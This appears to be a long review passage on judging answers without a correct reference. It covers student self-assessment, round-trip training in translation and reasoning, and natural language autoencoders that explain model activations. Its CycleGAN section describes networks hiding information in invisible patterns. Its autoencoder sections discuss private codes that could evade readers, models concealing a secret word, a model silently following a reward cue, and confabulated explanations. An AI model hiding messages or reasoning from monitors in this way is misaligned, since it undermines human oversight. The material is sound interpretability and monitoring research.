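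The results also suggest that some students may have lowered their grades because their example looked short beside the expert's, without examining the content of either one. Students tended to give higher grades to longer examples, and the expert examples were longer than the students' own for all eight concepts. Grading by length would improve calibration when short examples were bad, but it would also lead students to grade good short examples too low. Students with expert examples did seem better at ranking their own examples from worst to best, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

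Froese and Roelle suggest also showing students examples of low and medium quality. This would show them the boundary between partial and full credit, and would help a student whose own example was already good. If the examples varied in length, students would also be less tempted to judge quality by length.

### Predicting with the answer in view

So far, seeing the correct answer has improved judgement or left it unchanged, but *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) describes a situation in which it makes judgement worse. Students usually see the question and answer together while studying, but only the question on the test. If they predict their test result while the answer is in front of them, they have trouble imagining not knowing the answer.

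People have the same trouble when they judge what others know. Koriat and Bjork describe an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and predicted whether a listener would recognise it. They expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners succeeded less than 3% of the time. The tappers could presumably hear the tune in their heads, and could not ignore it when predicting what listeners would recognise.

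Koriat and Bjork studied the effect with pairs of words, a cue and an answer. They distinguish how likely the cue is to bring the answer to mind from how closely related the two words seem when both are present. When people hear "lamp" and say the first word they think of, about 71% say "light". When they hear "find", only 2.5% say "seek". But "find" and "seek" look closely related side by side, because the reader no longer has to think about the other words "find" might suggest. Recall depends more on how likely the cue is to bring the answer to mind, but people predict their recall more from how related the words seem together.

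In their first experiment, 24 students saw 60 word pairs for four seconds each. As soon as a pair disappeared, while the answer was still fresh in their minds, they stated the probability that they would recall the second word when shown the first. The test began about a minute after the last pair.

Overall, the students predicted that they would recall 61% of the words and recalled 58%, which is not a significant difference. But they were overconfident about unrelated pairs and underconfident about strongly associated ones. Koriat and Bjork had also expected overconfidence about weakly associated pairs, such as "find" and "seek", but did not find a significant amount. In an earlier experiment of Koriat's, students predicted 29% recall for unrelated pairs and managed 19%, while for related pairs they predicted 65% and managed 67%. The illusion is therefore strongest for pairs in which the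 cue word helps the learner least at the test.

Nelson and Dunlosky found that people predict their recall far more accurately some time after studying than immediately afterwards, but only if they see the cue without the answer. They can then try to recall the answer and use the result as their prediction. Marzano Research's *Recommendation 6a Teach students how to use delayed judgment of learning techniques* (2023) offers this as classroom advice for teachers and lists the level of evidence for it as low.

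These results are compatible with the benefit of standards because grading an answer and predicting a test result are different judgements. A student grading a finished answer judges how well it matches the correct definition, so seeing that definition gives them the information they need. To predict a test result, a student must judge what they will remember later without help. The correct definition won't be available during the test, so seeing it while predicting makes the student overestimate how well they will do.

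The two are easy to confuse in practice. Someone studying with flashcards turns the card over, sees that the answer was nearly right, and decides while still looking at it that the card needs no more work. The first judgement benefits from the answer and the second suffers from it. It would be safer to grade the attempt with the answer in view, put the card away, and decide whether to drop it only after another attempt. (The same distinction applies to a language model that learns to state its confidence from judgements made with the correct answer in view.)

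Students in Nederhand and colleagues' 2019 experiment predicted their score on each text before the test and graded each answer after recalling it. Practice with standards mostly made their predictions more cautious, lowering them from 3 points too high on average to 8 points too low, and did not make them more accurate overall. The drop helped low performers, who had been too optimistic. But medium performers, whose predictions had been almost perfect on average, predicted 16 points too low with standards.

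Koriat and Bjork (2006) later tested two ways to reduce the illusion. One made learners more sensitive to how easily they could retrieve an answer, and the other encouraged them to base their predictions on a theory of what makes recall hard. Both worked on the practised material, but only the theory-based method helped with new items. Practice with standards probably works more through experience than through theory, so its benefits may not carry over to very different tasks.

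### Whether better judgement leads to better learning

Accurate self-assessment is useful to a student mainly because it shows what to study next. Researchers had trouble finding this benefit at first. In a 1992 experiment, Begg, Martin and Needham found that people who monitored their learning more accurately remembered less, and concluded that monitoring makes no valuable contribution to memory. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) pointed out in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* that Begg and colleagues had fixed the study time for every item, so learners could not spend more time on the items they knew they had not learned.

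Thiede and colleagues had 66 students read six texts of more than 1,100 words each, on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, a second wrote them immediately after each text, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated how well they had understood each text and took a first test. They saw only their total score, were free to choose which texts to reread, and then took a second test on all six.

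Thiede and colleagues measured accuracy by how closely the order of each student's comprehension ratings for the texts matched the order of their test scores. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. This measure differs from calibration because a student can rank the texts perfectly and still be overconfident about all of them. The ranking matters more for deciding what to reread, although overconfidence could still make a student stop too early.

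Students who wrote keywords after a delay ranked the texts much more accurately than the other two groups. De Bruin and colleagues give typical correlations from keyword studies as 0.71 with delayed keywords and 0.25 without keywords. They argue that writing keywords later forces students to draw on long-term memory, as the test will. Immediately after reading, students can recall five words even from a text they understood badly. Reading someone else's keywords did not improve accuracy. In Hartmann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a fellow student's attempt prepared learners for a lesson as well as their own did. Studying someone else's attempt may be enough to learn how a solution works, but it gives learners little information about what they themselves can remember.

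All three groups did about equally well on the first test, so writing keywords had not taught the students noticeably more. The delayed-keyword group then concentrated more on the texts it had understood least. It did not reread significantly more texts than the others, but it scored higher on the second test. This is good evidence that accurate monitoring can improve learning when students are free to act on it. The groups were small, though. The students also never compared their keywords with a correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement in self-assessment from such a comparison would have the same effect.

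Van Loon and Roebers' results suggest that comparison with a correct answer might not improve self-assessment, at least for children. They asked children which concepts they would like to study again, before and after showing them the correct definitions. Fourth graders chose 34% of the concepts they had got completely wrong before seeing the definitions, and 51% afterwards. For sixth graders, the figure hardly changed, from 55% to 56%. Even after seeing the correct definitions, the children left out about half of the concepts they had got completely wrong and more than two-thirds of those for which they had given only one correct idea. They were only marking what they would restudy if they had the chance, so choosing more would have had no downside for them.

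## What a successful round trip proves in back-translation and cycle consistency

Van Loon and Roebers could show children the correct definitions because someone had already written them. Often no correct answer exists yet, for example when a model translates a new sentence into a language with few translators. A round trip doesn't need one, because it converts the output back to the form of the input and compares the result with the input, which is always available.

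A forward map f turns an input x into an intermediate z, such as an English sentence into its Wolof translation. A backward map g then turns z back into English. The cycle loss is the distance d between the original and what comes back:

Cycle loss = d(x, g(f(x)))

The distance might count mismatched words or pixels. Training adjusts f, g or both to reduce it, and cycle consistency requires it to be zero or close to zero. Because the formula never compares z with a correct translation, nobody has to supply one, but a low loss also does not show directly that z is right.

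### From checking translations to training on them

Attia and Fikri (2026) mention in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* that Huang used round trips in 1990 to help people check translations into languages they did not know. In 2016, Sennrich and colleagues used back-translation to create training data. They had one model translate human-written sentences from the target language into the source language, then trained a second model to recover the original sentences from these possibly clumsy translations. This amounts to a cycle loss in which the first step stays fixed.

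The same year, He and colleagues introduced dual learning, in which each of two opposite tasks provides feedback for the other. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) defines two tasks as a dual pair if the distance d between an input and its reconstruction stays within a fixed tolerance for every input. The reward is proportional to exp(−λ·d), where λ sets how sharply the reward falls as the reconstruction gets worse.

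CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, applied the idea to images, such as aerial photographs and maps, without needing matched pairs. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Other networks were trained to tell real images from generated ones, which pushed F and G to produce realistic images. The training also used a cycle loss in both directions, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖, where x is a photograph and y is a map.

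Instruction back-translation, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains models to follow instructions. A model reads a passage from the web and writes an instruction that the passage might answer. It then rates these pairs of instructions and passages, and is trained on the ones it rates highest. As in Sennrich and colleagues' method, the model learns to produce text that a person wrote. The rating replaces the return trip, so the quality of the data depends on how well the model judges which instructions fit.

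### What a low loss guarantees

Many backward models assign a probability q(x|z) to every possible input. Training then raises the average of log q(x|z) for the true inputs. This average has an exact relation to mutual information, I(X;Z), which is the amount by which knowing the intermediate reduces uncertainty about the input. Let H(X) be the uncertainty beforehand and p(x|z) the actual probability of input x given intermediate z. Then, with E standing for the average over inputs and their intermediates,

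I(X;Z) = H(X) + E[log p(x|z)]

The backward model's q is only an estimate of p. Replacing p with q lowers the average by the KL divergence between them, which is never negative:

E[log p(x|z)] − E[log q(x|z)] = average over z of D(p‖q) ≥ 0

Together, these give a lower bound:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|z)]

*Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) credits the bound to Barber and Agakov and notes that it is exact when q equals p. Because H(X) depends only on the data, raising the reconstruction likelihood raises a lower bound on the information that the intermediate carries about the input, as *Escaping Local Views* (2026) also proves.

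The bound does not say how the intermediate expresses this information. Let π be any permutation of the possible intermediates, which swaps their labels around. Define a new forward map f′(x) = π(f(x)) and a new backward map g′(z) = g(π⁻¹(z)), which undoes the swap before decoding. Then

g′(f′(x)) = g(π⁻¹(π(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

If we relabel the intermediates one-to-one and adjust the return mapping to match, every input still comes back exactly as before. The loss is therefore the same, and so is the mutual information, because the relabelling loses nothing. But the intermediates may now mean something completely different to a reader.

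Suppose a model translates three English words into French, and a second model translates them back:

| English word | Correct French | Model's French | Back in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | chien | chat | dog |
| cat | chat | cheval | cat |
| horse | cheval | chien | horse |

Every round trip is perfect even though every translation is wrong. If the three words are equally common, H(X) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The backward model gives the right English word a probability of 1, so E[log q(x|z)] is zero and the bound is also 1.58 bits, the most that any translation could achieve. Only one of the six ways to match the three English words with the three French ones is correct, but all six can have perfect round trips.

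Translating back with a correct French–English dictionary would expose the errors, because chat, cheval and chien would become cat, horse and dog, and all three round trips would fail. Checking that the output is real French would not expose them, because all three are real words.

Round trips can also fail when the translation is right. She and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about a quick brown fox. A correct German translation uses "schnelle", which the backward model might turn into "fast" instead of "quick", lowering the reward.

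### The image that CycleGAN hid

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports a case in which the round trip worked for the wrong reason. The researchers trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When the model converted a photograph to a map and back, details often reappeared that were not visible in the map. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, areas that had looked blank showed a faint, fine-grained pattern that a real map lacked.

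They then added noise to the maps to find out where the information was. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise, which varied over larger areas, did little harm. The backward network was therefore relying mostly on the hidden pattern, and much less on the shapes a person would recognise as a map.

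Chu and colleagues attribute this to photographs containing more information than maps. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map omits details such as roof colours and the positions of trees. An ordinary map therefore cannot contain enough information to rebuild the exact photograph, but the cycle loss requires an exact reconstruction. By hiding the missing details in the map, the model could rebuild the photograph while keeping the map realistic.

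The backward network also became more sensitive to faint patterns as training went on. Chu and colleagues could make it produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a barely visible signal to an unrelated map. Training the networks together had in effect taught one to encode information in faint patterns and the other to decode it.

The visible maps may still have been good ones, but the successful round trips were not evidence of it. Text has less room for an invisible pattern, though word choice and order could carry extra information in a similar way. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility for their written descriptions.)

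### A case where the translations improved

Attia and Fikri's experiment shows that round trips can still be useful for training. They started with NLLB-200, a model that translates between about 200 languages, and trained it to translate English into another language and back. They used GRPO to reward the model when the English came back close to the original. They didn't train on the human translations in the dataset, so they could use such translations to test the forward direction separately.

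They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation, mostly in short runs of characters. Across six languages, including Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara, the average score rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger one. (The paper gives higher averages for the untrained models, but they do not match its scores for the individual languages.) Ordinary back-translation did about as well, averaging 36.2 and 38.4, but it needed real sentences in the target language, while the round-trip method needed only English ones.

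Attia and Fikri also worried that the model might learn to write nonsense that it could translate back. They used separate language models to estimate how probable the translations were as ordinary text in each language. The estimates rose for five of the six languages and fell very slightly for Bhojpuri, so they gave no sign that the model had learned to write such nonsense.

The model's starting point probably explains much of the difference from CycleGAN. NLLB-200 had already been trained to translate, and a KL penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Replacing every word with a different one would have required a large change and earned no more reward than translating correctly. Attia and Fikri also applied the reward to the return step, so the model had little direct incentive to make its forward translations easier to decode at the expense of their meaning.

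### Rebuilding a question from its solution

Round trips are harder to interpret in reasoning, because a solution is not a translation of its question. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) used them to choose between solutions from a small language model. The model writes five solutions to a question, and if at least three have the same answer, the method accepts that answer. Otherwise, a separate model writes a question to fit each solution, and the method picks the solution whose question is most like the original.

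The similarity score is 0.4 times BLEU plus 0.6 times cosine similarity. BLEU measures how many word sequences the two questions share. The cosine similarity compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each question. To write the questions, Kim and Yoon fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with about 258 million parameters, on pairs of solutions and questions. The models that wrote the solutions were bad at writing the questions.

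On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no answer had a majority among the five generated for 36.5% of questions, on average across eight models. For these questions, choosing the most common answer was right 19.2% of the time, and choosing by the question regenerated from each answer was right 22.1% of the time. The second method was still wrong in almost four-fifths of these cases, though in some of them all five answers may have been wrong. Its average gain over the whole test was about 1.4 percentage points.

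The gain was much larger on StrategyQA, where accuracy in the disputed cases rose from 36.9% to 48.0%. But StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no, and five yes-or-no answers always contain a majority, so the disputed cases must have included outputs that gave neither answer. The method may have improved accuracy there by rejecting unusable outputs, without recognising better reasoning.

One of Kim and Yoon's examples shows why a wrong solution can still lead back to the right question. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the solution, she sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and makes 9 × 2 = $18. If the last line instead read 9 × 2 = 16, the solution would still contain all the facts of the problem, so a backward model could write the same question. The answer "$18" alone is correct but contains almost nothing from which to rebuild the question.

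The similarity score therefore mostly measures how fully and accurately a solution restates its question. It can catch a solution that gets a number from the question wrong or leaves out a condition. Small models often make such mistakes, which may be why the method helps at all. The score is much less likely to catch a bad calculation or an invalid inference from correctly stated facts.

A good backward model can even hide mistakes by correcting them. In another of Kim and Yoon's examples, Marco and his dad have picked 30 pounds of strawberries, 11 of them picked by his dad. At one point, the solution gives 11 pounds as the dad's own weight, but Flan-T5 still produced a sensible question about the weight of the strawberries. Hase and Potts use altered questions to avoid rewarding a restated question.

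### Hiding one number

A more demanding test is to hide part of the question and have the model recover it from the answer. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) hides a number in the question, gives the model a candidate answer, and counts how often the model predicts the hidden number exactly. A candidate answer is more likely to be correct if the model often recovers the number from it.

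She and colleagues turned this kind of test into a training reward. In their example, a box holds 3 red and 5 blue balls, and the model must give the total. The model cannot recover the question from the answer, 8, because "What is 10 − 2?" has the same answer. But if only the 5 is missing from the question, the model can calculate 8 − 3 = 5. A wrong answer of 9 would give 9 − 3 = 6 instead of 5 and earn less reward. The test can therefore catch arithmetic mistakes that would leave a regenerated question unchanged.

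Training with this reward raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points on four sets of competition maths problems. Using the test to choose between answers, without any training, raised accuracy by 9.3 points. In translation, where the comparison is between sentences, the average COMET score rose from 87.0 to 89.1 across 756 language directions. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality. Accuracy and COMET are separate from the training reward, so gains on them are better evidence of improvement than a higher reward would be.

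The test can still miss an error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. Suppose the model is asked for the total of 3 and 5 but thinks "total" means the product. It answers 15, then recovers the hidden 5 by calculating 15 ÷ 3. It gets the full reward even though the correct answer is 8. She et al. choose which part to hide so that the reverse question has a unique answer, but this would not prevent the model from misreading "total" the same way both times.

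An answer can also satisfy the question's conditions without being complete. If the task is to find every solution to x² = 9, the answer 3 passes when the model substitutes it into the equation, even though −3 is missing. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore requires an answer to pass both a backward check against the conditions and a forward check of the reasoning and its completeness. A revised solution must pass both checks again. Mathematical software does the exact calculations.

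The test used 170 competition problems and seven model settings, with no training. The two checks together did better than either alone, and average accuracy was 13.5 points higher than with the best published method in the comparison. But the model still determines what to check and whether the answer passes, so an error in interpreting the question could affect both checks.

### Recovering a question from hidden reasoning

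Some systems pass intermediate reasoning along as vectors instead of words. This saves tokens, but nobody can read the vectors to see whether they have lost a condition of the problem. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ReLAT, which briefly trains the model on each new question before it answers.

The model produces 16 vectors from the question, each a weighted average of the model's token embeddings. The same model then tries to rebuild the question from these vectors, and the method uses the error to adjust a small set of temporary weights. After 16 rounds of this, the adjusted model answers the original question. The method discards the adjustments before the next question.

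Yuan and colleagues compared ReLAT with a system that passes vectors along without checking them. They also trained a control for the same number of steps to reconstruct the question without going through the vectors. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition maths (AIME 2025), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Method | AIME 2025 | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
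| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answering | 46.7% | 53.0% | 39.9% |
| Vectors without a check | 53.3% | 75.3% | 45.5% |
| Reconstruction without the vectors | 50.0% | 67.2% | 40.4% |
| ReLAT | 63.3% | 74.0% | 48.0% |

The control shows that extra training on the question doesn't account for the whole gain, so sending the reconstruction through the vectors seems to matter. But ReLAT took about 1,168 seconds per problem, compared with 837 for the control and 434 for ordinary answering.

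The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 56.7% with unchecked vectors to 73.3%, a difference of only five problems out of 30. The result also depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Halving the rate reduced accuracy to 63.3%, and multiplying it by 2.5 reduced accuracy to 60.0%. If Yuan and colleagues chose the rate on these same problems, the 73.3% is probably somewhat inflated.

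Better answers do not show that the vectors contain faithful reasoning. Vectors that only stored the question would allow perfect recovery without containing any steps towards the answer. The same weights also produce and decode the vectors, so the vectors could use a code that only the model can interpret. The model generates the final answer from the original question, so a successful reconstruction doesn't show that it used the vectors' contents to reach that answer.

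Yuan and colleagues accept that reconstruction cannot guarantee correct reasoning, and call it a "structural check rather than a certificate of correctness." But they treat it as necessary, arguing that a state from which the question cannot be rebuilt must have lost relevant information. This seems too strong, because someone who has reduced Janet's problem to 9 × 2 can forget the ducks, the breakfast and the baking and still get the right answer.

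### Translating mathematics into Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. This check does not establish whether a theorem written in Lean means the same as the original English statement. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. A round trip is a way to score the translation without a correct version to compare it with.

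In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on paired English and Lean statements, one to translate English into Lean and the other to translate Lean into English. Shebzukhov then froze the Lean-to-English copy and trained the other further with GRPO. The reward was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original English statement and its back-translation.

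The average similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 held-out problems, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems. But this similarity was both the reward and the main measure of success, and the same frozen model translated back each time. The results therefore show that training raised the reward on new problems, but not that the Lean statements became more accurate.

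Shebzukhov also measured how well the model predicted existing Lean translations. The error rose slightly after training, from 0.680 to 0.691, which suggests that training did little harm but doesn't show that it helped. PutnamBench includes human-written Lean versions of its problems, so the model's translations could have been compared with these directly for meaning.

The model also sometimes earned a perfect reward for a useless translation, because its supposed Lean code looked so much like English that the back-translator repeated the original statement. Shebzukhov suspects that the model also exploited repeated patterns in the first set of problems, where many scores rose above 0.8, and considers the gain on PutnamBench more trustworthy.

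### Making false success harder

Freezing the backward model prevents the two models from inventing a code together, as CycleGAN's networks did. In the three-word example, a fixed and correct dictionary would expose every mistake. But Shebzukhov's forward model could still earn rewards by exploiting the frozen model's weaknesses. A separate backward model is also useful only if it makes different mistakes from the forward model. If both read "total" as "product", their outputs would still agree, just as they would if one model did both steps.

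A short intermediate leaves less room to copy the question or hide extra details. For example, giving the backward model only the final answer prevents it from reading the number hidden in the working. But if the intermediate is too short, even a good one may leave out something necessary. Yuan and colleagues found that four vectors were too few and that 32 worked no better than 16. A short code can also be wrong, like the one-word translations in the French example.

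External checks can catch errors that the round trip can miss. *FormaRL* (2025) rewards a Lean translation only if the Lean compiler accepts it and a language model judges that its meaning matches the original. The compiler would reject English sentences in place of code, but it would accept a valid statement of the wrong theorem, which the language model is meant to catch. In experiments, neither check was reliable enough alone.

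Similarly, *WorldCycle* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rewards video models for returning to the starting view after a movement and its reverse. A model that never moved would also end at the starting view, so *WorldCycle* adds rewards for following the commands and for image quality.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on what passing a strict round trip means. They translated 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into formal logic, back into English, and into logic again. Each step was a separate call to a model with no memory of the others. They then compared the two formal versions using a solver, a program that can determine whether two formulas are logically equivalent. This avoids the uncertainty of comparing sentences by similarity.

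Without repairs, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of rule. When a rule failed, a model tried to identify the faulty step and repair it, which raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that passing does not prove the first translation is accurate. If that translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formal version will probably match the first.

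They used another language model to compare the original rules with the English that came back. Across all the repair methods, the meaning had drifted into something unrelated or contradictory in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore useful evidence of a faithful translation, but far from conclusive. (The comparison model is itself unreliable on legal text, so these percentages are rough.)

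Repairs that made a rule pass the round trip did not always correct its meaning. With Claude Opus 4.6, 100 of the 150 traffic rules passed when the system chose a step to repair at random, and 128 passed when the model identified the faulty step. The published rates imply that the number of rules with drifted meaning fell from 24 to 15. With GPT-5.2, 60 of a set of 76 wildlife rules passed when the model diagnosed its own errors, and 72 passed when Claude diagnosed them. But the number with drifted meaning fell only from 18 to 17, so most of the extra passes did not come from correcting this kind of drift.

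## Reconstructing a model's activations from a written explanation

As a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use. The activations contain much of what the model has worked out so far, but people can't read them. A reader therefore can't check a written explanation of an activation by comparing it with the original, as they could with a translated traffic rule.

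Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to translate a model's activations into English by trying to reconstruct the activations from the English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026. Anthropic had already used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model:

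1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads a piece of text. The researchers take its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and h goes in where the numbers for that token would normally go. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z, a few short paragraphs long.
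3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text. This copy ends at the layer that produced h. A learned matrix and offset convert its last activation into a reconstruction, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so training can calculate which small changes to the weights would move ĥ closer to h. This calculation isn't possible for the verbaliser's weights, because they affect the error only through the words the verbaliser samples. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative squared error as its reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO for open models.

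They report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If h̄ is the average activation over many texts, then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that reconstructing from the explanations is no more accurate than guessing the average activation every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

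*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that for vectors of length 1, this reward amounts to a log-likelihood under a simple model of the activations. Reducing the error therefore raises a lower bound on how much information the explanations carry, as in other round trips. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that consistently relabelling the words would leave every reconstruction score unchanged here too.

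### What keeps the explanations readable

An ordinary language model is not trained to take an activation in place of a word, so an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given one. In some early runs that started with an untrained verbaliser, the text became garbled while FVE rose, presumably because the reconstructor had learned to decode text that no person could understand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. Claude listed four or five features, the last of which had to describe the very end of the text. For example, when a text about Korean history broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to finish the word "Joseon", the name of a dynasty. The researchers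 then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During this stage, a KL penalty discouraged the verbaliser's predictions from moving far from those it made just after the warm start. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress that the fluent English comes from the warm start and the penalty. Claude also wrote its summaries without seeing any activations, so the verbaliser starts out imitating guesses about a model's thoughts, and most of those guesses only describe the text.

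### Evidence that the explanations carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, although the reward depended only on reconstruction. Some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% after the warm start to 86%. A model with access to the original text would probably have done well on all five tests, so they cannot show that the explanations reveal anything hidden.

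Lek and colleagues checked whether explanations convey more than a text's general topic. They used pairs of similar texts with different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two or three times as probable as the other text's explanation did. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio rose to between three and eleven, depending on the model.

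Other experiments tested for information that the target model did not state. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable reader could have found most of this information without an NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave an NLA the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases.

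Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the explanation, they changed the rabbit to a mouse, the carrot to cheese and "habit" to "house". They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

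Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made odd answers more common, and was more effective than a random vector. The behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

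These edits are good evidence that the explanations refer to states that affect what the model does. Šekrst and Geld argue that the edits do not establish what those states are. The result would be the same if the model believed that even numbers bring a penalty, if the edit acted like a new instruction, or if it simply pushed the model towards odd numbers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden information like CycleGAN's by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï tested explanations with a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. This reconstructor did as well as the original one for a Qwen model but worse in some tests for a Gemma model, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some conventions of its own.

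The paraphrase tests would not detect a consistent falsehood, such as the word "dog" in every explanation of a text about cats, because a paraphrase or translation would preserve it.

### Confabulated details

The explanations contain many confabulations, which are specific, confident statements with no basis in the thing described. One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, though the prompt contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the writing steadily got worse.

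When the researchers deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's content, and that truth matters only because true claims are usually closest. For a text about Korean history, naming the wrong Korean king may bring the reconstruction closer to the original activations than naming no one. Rewarding reconstruction would then favour a specific guess over an admission of ignorance.

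Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, whose correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations contradicted the source text or had no support in it. (An unsupported claim might still happen to be true, and the judge was a language model, so these figures are not exact rates of falsehood.)

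In one example, a text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the sentence as being about someone's real name, but it listed the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

Longer training can also make explanations less useful in other ways. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at indicating a text's historical period and at mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful to the reconstructor may displace information useful to an auditor.

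### Starting from deliberately false explanations

If reconstruction favours accurate descriptions, it should correct a bad warm start. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in a July 2026 study cited by Lek and colleagues. They used Anthropic's published code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the simplest test, they added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the total, removed it completely. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changed gave the reconstructor no information about the activation, so the space was better used for other words.

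They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries so that the love would be harder to remove. One summary compared the structure of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two explanations in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, one of which was about Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

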